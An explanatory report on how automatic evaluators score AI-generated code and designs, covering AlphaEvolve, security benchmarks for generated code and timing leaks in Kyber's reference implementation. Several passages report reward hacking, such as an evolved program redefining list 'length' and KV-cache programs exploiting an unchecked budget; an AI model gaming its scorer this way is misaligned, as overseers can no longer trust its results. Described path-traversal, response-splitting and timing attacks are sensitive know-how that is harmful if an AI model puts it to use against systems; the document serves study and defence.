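# Properties a passing automated evaluator leaves unmeasured

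## How generated code and designs are scored, and which properties can go unscored

AI systems now write programs, algorithms and circuit designs faster than people can read them, so software called an automatic evaluator does much of the reviewing. It runs each attempt, measures or checks something about it, then accepts, rejects or scores it. This method suits problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to test, and it has produced new mathematics, faster numerical code and parts of computer chips. But an evaluator measures only what its designer programmed it to measure. A program can score well and still be open to attack, leak a secret through how long it takes to run, lose accuracy to rounding, or need more time and memory than its users can spare.

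### The generate-and-score loop

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, shows how such a system works. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe it, the user supplies a starting program, with comments marking the blocks that the system may change, and an evaluation function, usually in Python. The starting program can be crude, so long as it runs. The evaluation function takes a candidate and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better. The system then repeats a short cycle:

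1. It draws a parent program from a database of past attempts, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and the user's instructions.
3. A large language model replies with an edit: a passage of code to find and a passage to put in its place.
4. The system applies the edit, which gives a child program.
5. The evaluator runs the child and returns its scores.
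6. The child goes into the database with its scores attached.

Candidates with high scores tend to become the parents of the next round, though the database also keeps some variety so that the search does not settle too early. The user can stage the tests so that weak candidates fail one that needs little compute before they reach one that needs more. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study of mathematicians using AlphaEvolve, notes that the system cannot modify the evaluation function. The user can guide the search only through the scores or the wording of the prompt, and the scores determine which candidates survive.

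Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, ran the loop on 67 mathematical problems. One of their examples is finding a graph on 50 points with as many edges as possible and no cycles of length three or four. A suitable score is the number of edges minus a penalty for each forbidden cycle. For most problems, they evolved a program that searches for the graph or other object, rather than evolving the object itself. They ran each program for a fixed time (for example, 100 seconds) and scored it by the best object it found. It hardly matters if the search program is ugly or slow, because the mathematician keeps the object and can throw the program away. In engineering, the program is usually the product, so its users also get the qualities that the score didn't measure.

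### Artifacts, gates and oracles

An *artifact* is the program, algorithm, software patch or circuit design that the system generates and the evaluator judges. The *objective* is the quantity that the evaluator scores and the generator tries to improve, such as speed. A *gate* is a pass-or-fail check that the artifact must clear whatever its score.

Two of Google's own uses of AlphaEvolve show the difference between an objective and a gate. Novikov and colleagues used it to rewrite an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips (TPUs). The objectives were smaller area and lower power consumption, and the gate was that the circuit must still compute the same thing. They also used it to speed up the compiled code of FlashAttention, a routine at the core of many language models. The objective was execution time, and the gate compared each new version with the unmodified code on randomly chosen inputs.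 Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The routine ran 32% faster. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* makes the same distinction for customers, whose code should already work before the search improves its performance.

"Work" here means *functional correctness*, giving the required output for each permitted input. A *specification* states what the artifact must do. Testing against it also takes a *test oracle*, the rule that decides whether an observed output is right. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, gives the example of a function that identifies leap years. Given 1900, the function returns "false". To accept that answer, the oracle must be given the rule that century years are leap years only when they are divisible by 400. In the FlashAttention work, the old code served as the oracle, so an output counted as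 right if it agreed with the old code's output. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) points out that one engineer's oracle may differ from another's.

An *unscored property* matters to users but has no effect on the evaluator's verdict. Designers of these systems know that such properties exist. Novikov and colleagues mention that simplicity is hard to write into an evaluation function, and they let users have a second language model grade it. They also weighed such properties themselves when choosing a method to find a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers. They preferred AlphaEvolve to another machine-learning method partly because it produced code that engineers could read, debug and predict.

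### One verdict, two sorting functions

Suppose a specification requires a function that sorts a list of numbers in ascending order. The evaluator generates a thousand random lists of at most 20 numbers, runs the function on each, and compares the result with that of Python's built-in sorting routine. One candidate uses merge sort, which splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges them. Another uses insertion sort, which takes the numbers one by one and moves each back past every larger number before it. Both sort all thousand lists correctly and pass.

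To sort a list of *n* numbers in reverse order, insertion sort compares every pair, which takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons. Merge sort never needs more than about *n* log₂ *n*. With 20 numbers, that is 190 comparisons against at most 69, and nobody would notice the difference. With a million numbers, it is about 500 billion against at most 19 million. At 100 million comparisons a second, merge sort finishes in a fifth of a second and insertion sort in 83 minutes.

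If two artifacts get the same verdict but differ in a property, nobody can work out that property from the verdict alone. More tests of the same kind do not help, because both functions would pass on a million short lists just as they did on a thousand.

Language models tend to write merge sort or call a library, which gives some reason to think that a passing sorting function is probably fast. That inference relies on knowledge of the generator, and heavy search undermines it. If only speed is scored and deleting a safety check makes a program slightly faster, versions without the check will win and become parents. So an unscored property may not just drift at random, because the search pushes against it wherever it lowers the score.

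### Unexamined, misjudged or gamed

The sorting evaluator failed to distinguish the two functions because it did not account for running time. This failure is easy to confuse with two others.

An evaluator can measure a property and still score it incorrectly. Suppose it times sorting functions, but only on very short lists. Insertion sort is often faster there than algorithms that scale better, so the evaluator scores it higher even though it is much slower on long lists. Georgiev and colleagues encountered a similar problem in mathematics. Some of their problems required a function to be positive everywhere, but a program can evaluate a function only at finitely many points, so a candidate can be positive at every tested point and negative somewhere in between.

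The generator may also find a flaw in the scoring and earn points without doing the task. For example, a sorting function could return a custom object that counts as equal to anything, so a comparison with the output of Python's own routine would always succeed. Bäuerle and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments and found that such exploits, usually called reward hacking, were a frequent failure. In one participant's run, AlphaEvolve created a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it.

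Shapes defined by polynomial equations can have singular points, where they cross themselves or come to a cusp. Geometers try to remove these points by repeating an operation called a blow-up. To prove that the repetition ends, they look for a ranking function, which gives each stage a value that keeps decreasing but cannot decrease forever. No general ranking function is known for number systems in which adding enough 1s together gives 0. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, Bérczi (2026) built a simplified simulator of the process and used AlphaEvolve to search for one.

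In the first few runs, the evolved functions scored well without using any geometry. Their input mistakenly included values that changed with time, such as the number of "exceptional divisors" created so far. Each blow-up adds one, so a function that subtracts this number from a large constant falls at every step, whatever the shape looks like. Bérczi responded by restricting the function to a fixed list of numbers computed from the current stage. He also had the evaluator call the function twice on the same numbers and reject it if the answers differed, which catches functions that count their own calls.

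After the loophole was closed, a day-long run found a ranking function with no violations on any of the 71 test shapes. The language model GPT-5.2 Pro then found a polynomial outside the test set on which the function failed. The function had passed because the test set lacked that polynomial, not because the run had exploited another loophole. Bérczi added the polynomial, enlarged the set to 100, and got a new function that passed all 100, though still without a proof that it works in general.

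When an evaluator leaves a property unchecked, a search can exploit the gap to raise its score. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), the evolved programs had to choose which entries a language model should keep in its working memory, within a fixed budget. The evaluator never checked that the list of kept entries had the length the budget allowed, and the search found programs that took advantage of this. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that a single cheating program with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and fill later generations with copies of its trick. The paper proposes having a second AI agent read each passing candidate and judge whether it addresses the problem or exploits the scoring.

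Insertion sort would satisfy that agent. It does sort, and it earns its score without exploiting anything. Unexamined properties are the main concern from here on because there is no trick to catch, and someone has to think of the property before anyone can look for it.

### What it takes to judge a property

Properties differ in how much evidence they require, and five kinds are worth keeping apart.

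Some properties can be checked in **one run**, such as whether the artifact crashes, gives a wrong answer for a particular input, or returns a list of the wrong length. An evaluator that already runs the artifact can usually add such checks with little extra work.

A program is functionally correct only if every run is correct, and secure only if no input lets an attacker in. One bad run disproves either property, but test runs can prove it only if they cover every permitted input, and a function of two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ of those. This is why experts in the FlashAttention work finished by reasoning about the code after the random tests.

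Some faults can be detected only by comparing at least two runs. For example, a password check that compares characters from the left and stops at the first mismatch correctly refuses two wrong guesses, but takes slightly longer on the one that begins with more of the right characters. Neither run is faulty by itself, but the difference in timing leaks information about the password, so equal timing is a *two-run property*. Bérczi's double call was also a two-run check, though it was meant to expose hidden memory.

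**Growth with input size** describes how running time increases as inputs get larger without limit. A measurement at one size can't determine this, because many growth curves pass through the same point. If the time quadruples with each of several successive doublings of the input, that is good evidence of quadratic growth. Analysis of the code can establish the growth rate conclusively.

The last group contains properties that depend on **the relation between an artifact and its surroundings**, so inspecting the artifact alone cannot verify them. The seven-line rule that AlphaEvolve found for assigning jobs in Google's data centers does not reject machines that are too small for a job. The rule is safe because Google's scheduler, Borg, first discards the unsuitable machines, so the rule ranks only the rest. In a scheduler without that filter, the same code could assign a job to a machine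 that is too small.

A property may have several of these requirements at once. For example, equal timing means that a program takes the same time to run regardless of its secret inputs. Checking it requires comparing two runs, it has to hold for every pair of secrets, and it can depend on the compiler and the processor.

### Checking each product after it is made

This bears on a dispute about open-ended AI, systems that keep producing things their observers did not expect. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that such systems are unpredictable by definition, because whatever date an observer's knowledge stops at, some later artifacts will be harder to predict. They conclude that verifying safety once, at deployment, is not enough. AlphaEvolve is at most partly open-ended because its user fixes the objective, but they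 count its predecessor, FunSearch, among the applications of open-ended methods.

One defence of unpredictable search is that, where checking is possible, people can check each artifact after it is made instead of predicting it. This defence has considerable merit. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) observes that AI discovery has advanced fastest where verification is formal, automated and takes few resources, as in code, mathematics and algorithm design. Novikov and colleagues credit automatic evaluation with letting AlphaEvolve avoid its language model's incorrect suggestions. But according to Li's *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), when a generated program passes its tests or a proof passes its proof checker, the result supports the claim that it satisfies the stated constraints. The defence therefore covers only the constraints that someone stated, and how far it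 holds once an artifact is in use is a separate question.

Which properties go unscored matters in practice because generated code and designs are already in use. According to Google DeepMind's progress report *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026), the company regularly uses the AlphaEvolve system to help design its next generation of TPUs and has built one of the system's circuit designs directly into the silicon. AlphaEvolve has also tuned Google's Spanner database, and outside companies now use it for logistics, chip manufacturing and drug discovery. Unlike a flaw in a throwaway search program, a flaw in a chip remains for as long as the chip is running.

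## Application code that passes functional tests and can still be attacked

Much of the code that AI systems write is ordinary application code, such as login pages, file uploads, and routines that save a comment and show it to later visitors. This code takes input from strangers, some of whom are trying to break in. It is usually accepted if it passes a set of functional tests, which compare its output with the expected output, so its resistance to attack doesn't affect the result.

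In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), Zhao, Wang and colleagues measured how often code that passes functional tests is insecure. Their benchmark, SusVibes, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, imitates "vibe coding", in which a person describes a feature in plain language and a coding agent adds it to an existing project with little human review. A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code.

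### From an old security fix to a new request

Every SusVibes task begins with a human mistake. A developer of an open-source Python project once wrote a feature with a security hole, and someone later submitted a fix along with tests for the hole. Zhao and colleagues started from about 20,000 recorded fixes and put the suitable ones through this procedure:

1. Go back to the version of the project just before the fix, which contains both the feature and the hole.
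2. Have an AI agent delete the feature, including every line that the fix would later change.
3. Have a second agent write a request for the missing feature in the style of a GitHub issue. The request describes what the feature should do and leaves out security.
4. Have a third agent compare the request with the fixed code, line by line. If the fixed code does something that the request does not imply, delete a larger area and write the request again.
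5. Take the functional tests from the version before the fix, and the security tests from the fix itself.

They then ran the tests on three versions of each project. The version without the feature had to fail, the original flawed version had to pass the functional tests but fail the security tests, and the fixed version had to pass everything. This confirms that each task has a secure solution and that its functional tests cannot detect the flaw.

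A security test written for one fix may reject another that is just as safe. Five software engineers therefore read all the security tests and revised those that depended on details of the original solution. That left 186 tasks from 100 projects. The tasks cover 79 types of weakness in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of the flaws that lead to vulnerabilities. The average task has 67 functional tests and three or four security tests.

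Zhao and colleagues tested four language models in each of three agent frameworks. The combination that produced the most working code, SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet, solved 57.0% of the tasks, but only 11.8% with code that was also secure, so 79.3% of its working solutions failed the security tests. Across all twelve combinations, the figure was about 76%, although the agents' instructions included a reminder to follow best security practices.

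Every task involves a feature that a human developer had already got wrong, so these percentages do not apply to generated code in general. But a solution counted as "secure" may still have another vulnerability, because the security tests cover only the one that somebody found and fixed.

### One redirect, from request to attack

Buildbot is an open-source tool that builds and tests software automatically, and teams control it through a web interface. When a user logs in or out, the interface redirects the browser to another page. One SusVibes task is to write the code for this redirect. The code receives an address from other parts of the program and must put it in the "Location" header of the server's response.

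SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet wrote code that passes functional tests but can still be attacked. The code converts the redirect address to bytes and copies it into the header, and ordinary redirects work.

Each header in a web response is a line of text that ends with a line break. An attacker can send a victim a logout link whose redirect address contains an encoded line break followed by "Set-Cookie: SESSION=attacker". The server copies the address into its response, and the victim's browser treats the part after the line break as a separate header and stores the cookie. If the cookie also applies to a more sensitive application on the same domain, the victim may log in there under a session identifier that the attacker chose and can then use to act as the victim. Buildbot's developers had fixed this vulnerability by cutting the address off at the first line break.

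In a library that manages login sessions, an agent's code stored each session's start time and maximum age but never compared them, so a stolen cookie would have worked indefinitely. In the web framework Django, an agent's password check returned early for some accounts, so an attacker could have learned which usernames existed by timing the responses.

### Inputs nobody listed

Functional correctness concerns only permitted inputs, so functional tests use inputs that a legitimate user might supply. An attacker looks for inputs that the author of the specification never considered. Take a function that returns the contents of a file that a user has uploaded:

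```python
def read_upload(name):
    return open("/srv/uploads/" + name).read()
```

A functional test of code that returns uploaded files by name might save a file called `report.txt`, call the function with that name and compare the result with what it saved. The function passes, and it would also pass with other ordinary names. But if an attacker calls it with `../../etc/passwd`, each `..` goes up one folder, so the path leads out of the uploads folder and the function returns the machine's list of user accounts.

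A programmer might try to prevent this by working out the full path first and refusing it unless it begins with `/srv/uploads`. That stops the first attack, but `../uploads_old/salaries.txt` still gets through because it leads to `/srv/uploads_old/salaries.txt`, which begins with the same characters even though it is in a different folder. The repaired function would pass a security test that tries only the first attack.

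Incomplete guards of this kind are common in generated code. In *DUALGAUGE*, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested models on 307 tasks, each described only in plain language, and examined a sample of the failures by hand. Nine of the ten failures to control input in that sample involved a guard that looked reasonable but did not stop the attack.

Comparing outputs may miss a flaw even when the test includes the attack. Patir and colleagues show two versions of a file-reading function that both return nothing when given a malicious path. One rejects the path. The other tries to open the file and fails, but might have succeeded on a machine where the file existed. To tell such versions apart, their system records which statements ran, and a language model judges from the record whether the program blocked the attack. The model's judgments matched human labels well overall, but less well on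 the few cases of SQL and code injection, where an attacker's input runs as a command.

### Scoring function and security together

An evaluator that scored only security could pass code that doesn't work. A version of `read_upload` that does nothing cannot leak a file, so a search that rewarded only security could settle on it. The evaluator therefore needs to check that code passes functional tests before scoring its security.

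*CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) contains 119 short tasks in five programming languages. Each task has two test oracles, one for function and one for security, and both check the same program. One task requires a function that accepts a web address only if it belongs to a given domain. The functional oracle checks that `music.example.com` counts as part of `example.com`. The security oracle checks that `attack-example.com` does not, which catches programs that only look at how the address ends. For other tasks, the security oracle measures running time or detects invalid memory access. Peng and colleagues also wrote a secure and an insecure solution to each task to confirm that the oracles can distinguish them.

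Suppose a model writes *n* programs for a task, *p* of them work, and *b* of them both work and pass the security test. Two measures follow:

- The **functionality-security gap** is (*p* − *b*)/*n*, the share of all programs that work but are insecure.
- The **conditional vulnerability rate** is (*p* − *b*)/*p*, the share of working programs that are insecure.

If 50 of a model's 100 programs work and 20 of those are also secure, the gap between the two rates is 30 percentage points. If the model improves to 90 working programs, 50 of them secure, the gap grows to 40 points, but the share of working programs that are insecure falls from 60% to 44%.

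Testing function and security on separate sets of tasks can hide a loss of function. SafeCoder is a method of further training models to write more secure code. Its developers tested the two separately and found a large gain in security with no loss of function. Peng and colleagues tested the same trained model on CWEval and found that the training had reduced the share of working programs from 30.8% to 15.4%, and the share of programs that were both working and secure from 13.8% to 7.4%. They suspect that the model had learned to avoid writing security-sensitive code. Ordinary functional benchmarks would miss this because they seldom require such code.

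Dai, Xu and Tao, in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, found that four methods for generating secure code, including SafeCoder, tended to remove vulnerable code along with the behavior it provided, and sometimes produced irrelevant output. The methods also turned some secure programs into insecure ones, about 4% on one set of tasks and 7% on another.

### Whether the gap is closing

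The best evidence on the trend comes from *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, October 2026), which covers 32 models from Google, OpenAI and five Chinese developers whose models anyone can download. It follows three successive releases from each developer, including smaller and cheaper versions where they exist. Each model wrote 100 programs for each of CWEval's 119 tasks from prompts that did not mention security, for a total of 380,800 programs across all models.

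Each developer's latest flagship model wrote code that both worked and was secure more often than its first flagship in the study. Every developer also narrowed the gap by at least one of the study's measures, but none closed it. With one attempt per task, the latest flagships had gaps of between 13 percentage points (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol) and 28 (Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro). OpenAI's gap had been 30 points with GPT-4o, and all of the improvement came with GPT-5.

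Google's gap between function and security barely changed, because both improved by similar amounts. The share of its flagship's programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%. Google did make progress on the share of working programs that were insecure, which fell from about 45% to about 30%.

With 50 attempts per task, the gap was smaller for every developer, because the 50 programs were more likely to include a secure one. This only helps someone who can identify the secure program, and functional tests don't show which one it is.

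Some weaknesses have also hardly improved, which the averages don't show. One is HTTP response splitting, the flaw in the Buildbot redirect. Another is log injection, in which an attacker forges log entries by putting line breaks in text that the program logs. Nearly all working programs had these flaws, whichever model wrote them, even though removing the line breaks is enough to fix either one. GPT-5, however, did this for response splitting in more than half of its working programs, but GPT-5.6 Sol lost part of that gain.

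Some newer models reintroduced flaws that their predecessors avoided. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never wrote code that let an integer grow past the largest value its type can hold, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so more often than any other developer's latest model. The latest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek also replaced a plain text search with a more general search that an attacker can make extremely slow.

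CWEval's tasks are short, and they were public before most of these models existed, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity. Results on whole projects are less encouraging. Endor Labs, which sells security software for coding agents, runs the *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, a leaderboard that uses a 200-task version of SusVibes. In its February 2026 tests, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 produced working code for 55.3% of tasks and working, secure code for 7.8%. By late April, the coding tool Cursor with GPT-5.5 reached 84.9% and 24.0%. The insecure share of working code fell from 86% to 72%, but the gap between the two rates grew from 48 percentage points to 61. Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 had the same functional score as Cursor with GPT-5.5, but produced working, secure code for only 11.2% of tasks.

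A July 2026 test of four models supports the same conclusion. Ilya Kabanov of the research organization The Weather Report ran it, and Checkmarx, which sells application-security products, paid for it. Checkmarx's *Capability Without Security* states that The Weather Report kept full control of the design and conclusions. The models were Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The 200 tasks came from SusVibes and an older benchmark, CyberSecEval.

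*AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the models produced working code for 83% to 95% of tasks, and code that both worked and lacked the targeted flaw for 24% to 36%. Checkmarx gives the second range as a share of the working code, not of all answers. On either reading, more than half of the working code had the flaw.

An agent's ability to run and revise its own code does not ensure that the code is both correct and secure. Patir and colleagues compared three agents on DualGauge's Python tasks. Codex and OpenHands both ran GPT-5.4, but Codex passed all the functional and security tests on 24.3% of tasks and OpenHands on 9.5%. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 4.9%, compared with 10.2% for the same model without an agent framework. The agents wrote their own tests and stopped once these passed, so they did not re-examine guards in the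 code that were good enough to pass those tests.

These scores are low partly because the task descriptions did not specify the output format, and most of the functional failures that Patir and colleagues examined were format errors. The tasks also gave agents no existing code or tests to work from. The large difference between Codex and OpenHands is still informative because both used the same model on the same tasks.

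### What scanners miss

Running an attack against every program takes work, so many evaluators instead use a static scanner, which searches the source code for known insecure patterns without running it. The paper introducing SecurityEval, an early benchmark, compared the scanner CodeQL with manual inspection on code from GitHub Copilot. According to Santos de Moura and colleagues, CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of the samples, and people found it in 73.84%. If the manual count was right, CodeQL missed at least three of every four flawed samples. The result dates from 2022 and is weak evidence about current models or the current version of CodeQL.

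Peng and colleagues show how a CodeQL rule can miss unsafe code. The rule flags code that checks whether a web address contains "example.com", since `a.example.com.attack.com` would pass that check. If the programmer first stores "example.com" in a variable and then makes the same check, the code is just as unsafe, but the rule no longer flags it.

The paper also gives an example of code that it says CodeQL wrongly flags as unsafe, but the code as printed is unsafe. It checks whether the last two parts of the site's name end in "example.com", so `attack-example.com` gets through. Manual inspection is a better standard than a scanner, but reviewers also miss vulnerabilities.

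Using several scanners has limited benefit. Dai and colleagues ran three on generated code and found the results often inconsistent and sometimes contradictory. Language models used as detectors raised many false alarms.

### Prompts and reviews

The easiest remedy is to ask for secure code. The SusVibes agents already had a general reminder to write it, so Zhao and colleagues tried two stronger instructions on SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet.

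| Instruction | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| General security reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| First choose the likeliest weaknesses from a list | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| Avoid the specific weakness that the task targets | 55.4% | 15.1% |

Telling the agent the exact type of weakness raised the joint score by only 3.3 points. When the agent had to choose the types itself, it picked about seven per task, though usually only one was relevant, and it often missed that one. Some solutions that had been secure also stopped working, perhaps because the agent concentrated on security and neglected other requirements.

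On CWEval's shorter tasks, a one-sentence reminder raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's joint score from 43.2% to 47.1% but lowered Llama 3.1 70B's from 39.6% to 36.9%. In the July 2026 test, which used whole projects, a simple reminder produced gains of 1 to 8 points. Telling the models to reason harder did not improve security, and it halved the number of working solutions.

More structured procedures did better in that test. When a model first had to write a threat model, which lists who might attack the code and how, the share of working and secure solutions rose to 43–49%. A separate security review of the finished code brought it to 47–56%. The two steps together used four to five times as much computation as writing the code alone, and about half of the tasks still had no working and secure solution. In several cases, a model described the right defense in its plan and then left it out of the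 code.

A model's confidence in its own code is an unreliable guide to which code needs review. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) had three models estimate how likely their programs were to be secure. The models, mostly older and smaller than those in the July test, were generally overconfident. Sending the low-confidence programs back for repair removed few flaws and often broke working code.

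Changing the tools that generated code relies on can do more to prevent weaknesses. Many websites identify users with signed tokens, and one weakness CWEval tests for is failing to specify which signing algorithm a token may use. Santos de Moura and colleagues found this weakness in 73% of working Go programs but 4% of working Python programs. The Python library decodes a token only if the code specifies an algorithm, so nearly every Python program did.

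## Cryptographic code with correct outputs and secret-dependent timing

A program can produce the right output every time and still give away a secret. Take a server that receives encrypted messages. Each message ends with a 16-byte tag, which the sender computed from the message and a secret key. Nobody without the key should be able to produce it. The server computes the correct tag itself and compares it with the one it received:

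```python
def tags_match(received, correct):
    for i in range(16):
        if received[i] != correct[i]:
            return False
    return True
```

To forge a message, an attacker must find the one correct tag among 2¹²⁸ possibilities. But the function, like the password check described earlier, stops at the first mismatch, so a correct first byte makes it run slightly longer. The attacker can try all 256 values of the first byte, keep the one with the slowest reply, and go on to the second byte. That takes at most 256 × 16 = 4,096 guesses. Timings are noisy, but even if every guess needs a thousand repetitions, the total is about four million. *KyberSlash* (Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2025) cites an early timing attack that recovered passwords on TENEX, a 1970s operating system.

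This function returns `True` for the correct tag and `False` for any other, so it would pass any test that compares outputs, even one that tried every pair of tags. A safer version produces identical outputs but always checks all 16 bytes, records any difference, and returns a result only at the end.

### What "constant time" means

Cryptographers call the safer version *constant-time code*, although its running time may vary with public information, such as the length of a message. To define the term exactly, let *p* be the program's public inputs, *s* its secret inputs, and *T*(*p*, *s*) the trace, a record of everything an attacker can observe during the run. The program is constant-time if

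*T*(*p*, *s*) = *T*(*p*, *s′*) for every *p* and every two secrets *s* and *s′*.

In the tag example, the received tag is public because the attacker chose it, and the correct tag is secret. If the received tag begins with the byte 7F, the early-exit function makes one comparison when the correct tag begins with 00 and at least two when it begins with 7F. Constant time is a two-run property because it requires the traces to match whenever two runs differ only in their secrets. These traces differ, so the function is not constant-time.

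The definition cannot be applied until someone decides what the trace records. If it records only the output, the early-exit function passes whenever both secrets lead to a refusal. Almost nothing passes on a modern processor if the trace records the exact running time, because even two runs with the same secret rarely take equally long. Cryptographers therefore model what an attacker observes using features that they can read from the program and that largely determine its timing.

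In *SoK*, Brumley (2026) compares the models the field has used over two decades. The earliest, the program counter model of 2004–2005, includes only the sequence of executed instructions in the trace. It forbids branching on a secret but allows the lookup `table[secret]`. That was reasonable for smart cards, where every memory access took the same time. Larger processors keep recently used memory in a fast cache, so lookup time depends on which entry the program reads. Attackers soon used this to recover AES and RSA keys.

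The model that replaced it, which Brumley calls traditional, also puts every memory address into the trace. Intel preferred a looser rule that let secrets influence an address as long as all the possible addresses lay in the same cache line, the block (usually 64 bytes) in which a cache stores memory. Intel followed this rule in code it contributed to OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. The CacheBleed attack later recovered an RSA key from that code by measuring timing differences within a cache line.

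The traditional model also misses timing differences from instructions that take longer for some operands than for others. Two runs can therefore execute the same instructions at the same addresses and still differ in time. A stricter definition adds the operands of such instructions to the trace.

### A division in Kyber's reference code

Kyber lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open network and is designed to resist quantum computers. The US standards agency NIST has adopted it under the name ML-KEM. One computer publishes a public key, the other uses it to encrypt a random message, and the first recovers the message with its secret key, a step called decapsulation.

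People wrote Kyber's reference code, the official version on which many libraries are based. They took care to avoid branches and memory addresses that depend on secrets, and the code gave correct outputs. The properties that output tests leave unmeasured are the same whether a person or a language model wrote the program.

Decryption in Kyber yields 256 noisy numbers between 0 and 3,328, each of which stands for one bit. A number near the middle of the range means 1. A number near either end means 0, because the range wraps around at 3,329. In November 2023, the reference code decoded each number *t* with this line, where `KYBER_Q` is 3,329:

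```c
t = (((t << 1) + KYBER_Q/2)/KYBER_Q) & 1;
```

The line divides 2*t* + 1,664 by 3,329, drops the remainder, and keeps the last bit of the quotient. For *t* = 100, 1,700, and 3,300, the quotients are 0, 1, and 2, which give the correct bits 0, 1, and 0.

The division takes longer for some numbers than for others. On the Arm Cortex-M4, a common microcontroller, Bernstein and colleagues measured 3 clock cycles to divide a number between 1 and 2,047 by 3,329, and 5 cycles for a number between 2,048 and 32,767. So this line runs two cycles faster when the secret value *t* is below 192.

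The compiler determines whether the compiled program contains a division instruction. Compilers usually replace division by a fixed number with a multiplication and a shift, which are faster. A programmer who inspects the compiled code will probably see the multiplication and conclude that the line is safe. But when Bernstein and colleagues compiled the line for x86-64 processors with gcc 14.1, they got a division instruction with the option `-Os`, which optimizes for small program size, though not with `-O0` to `-O3`. Developers of small devices often choose `-Os`. For 32-bit MIPS processors, the same compiler produced divisions even when optimizing for speed.

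The team then turned the timing difference into an attack on a Raspberry Pi 2, where the compiled code calls a division subroutine. The subroutine takes 20 cycles longer once the number being divided reaches 3,329, which happens when *t* reaches 833. In Kyber512, the smallest version, the secret key consists of 512 numbers from −3 to 3, and the attacker may send any ciphertext for decapsulation. One specially built ciphertext makes a single *t* equal to 208 − 72*s*, where *s* is one number of the key:

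- If *s* is 3, the result is −8, which wraps around to 3,321, and the division is slow.
- If *s* is anything else, the result lies between 64 and 424, and the division is fast.

Other ciphertexts separate the remaining values of *s*, and the attacker repeats the process for each position in the key.

This division is called KyberSlash1. KyberSlash2 is a similar division in the code that compresses ciphertexts. Ciphertexts are normally public, but during decapsulation Kyber re-encrypts the recovered message to check that the ciphertext was valid, and the result of this second encryption has to stay secret.

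| Target | Flaw and version | Decapsulations | Time per key | Keys recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 2, timed by another process on it | KyberSlash1, Kyber512 | up to 1,835,008 | about 2 to 3½ hours | 10 of 10 |
| Cortex-M4, timed on the chip | KyberSlash2, Kyber768 | 6,144 | about 4 minutes | 10 of 10 |
| Cortex-M4, timed by a second device | KyberSlash2, Kyber768 | 24,576 | about 20 minutes | 10 of 10 |

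Bernstein and colleagues also recovered one key from a Snapdragon 888 smartphone chip after nearly 37 million decapsulations. The maintainers replaced the divisions with multiplications in December 2023, and at least a dozen other libraries followed.

To look for similar flaws elsewhere, the team used Valgrind, a tool that warns when a program's behavior depends on memory that was never initialized. In 2010, Adam Langley had used these warnings to build a leak detector called ctgrind. The tester marks the secret key as uninitialized, and Valgrind warns at every branch or memory address that depends on it. A later tool, TIMECOP, automates the procedure for SUPERCOP, a large public collection of cryptographic code. Valgrind did not warn about divisions, so Bernstein and colleagues wrote a patch that adds those warnings.

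They ran the patched tool on 1,283 implementations labeled as avoiding secret-dependent branches and addresses, plus four implementations of Kyber's ancestor, New Hope. It found divisions involving secrets only in New Hope compiled with gcc's `-Os` option. When they added every other key-exchange method of Kyber's type in the collection, the warnings pointed to 556 lines of code in 139 implementations. A warning means that a secret reaches a variable-time instruction, but the flaw may not be exploitable.

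The first scan took 87 minutes on a 128-core machine, or less than five minutes of processor time per implementation, including SUPERCOP's usual tests and benchmarks. This is fast enough that an evaluator for generated cryptographic code could run the same check, at least on its best candidates.

### A branch that Clang added

In June 2024, PQShield, a company that sells quantum-resistant cryptography, disclosed another leak in the Kyber reference code (CVE-2024-37880). Unlike the KyberSlash division, this leak was not visible in the source code.

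A function called `poly_frommsg` turns each bit of a secret message into a number, 1,665 for a 1 and 0 for a 0. The obvious way to write this is "if the bit is 1, store 1,665", but that is a branch on a secret. Kyber's programmers used a standard trick instead:

```c
mask = -bit;            /* all zeros or all ones */
r[j] = mask & 1665;     /* 0 or 1665 */
```

The same steps run for either bit, and the source contains no branch. But a compiler may change the steps as long as the output stays the same. Clang, one of the two most widely used C compilers, can infer that the mask has only two possible values, and on x86 processors it treats a branch as the faster way to choose between them. PQShield found that, with `-Os` and several other settings, Clang versions 15 to 18 compiled the careful code into the same instructions as the obvious code.

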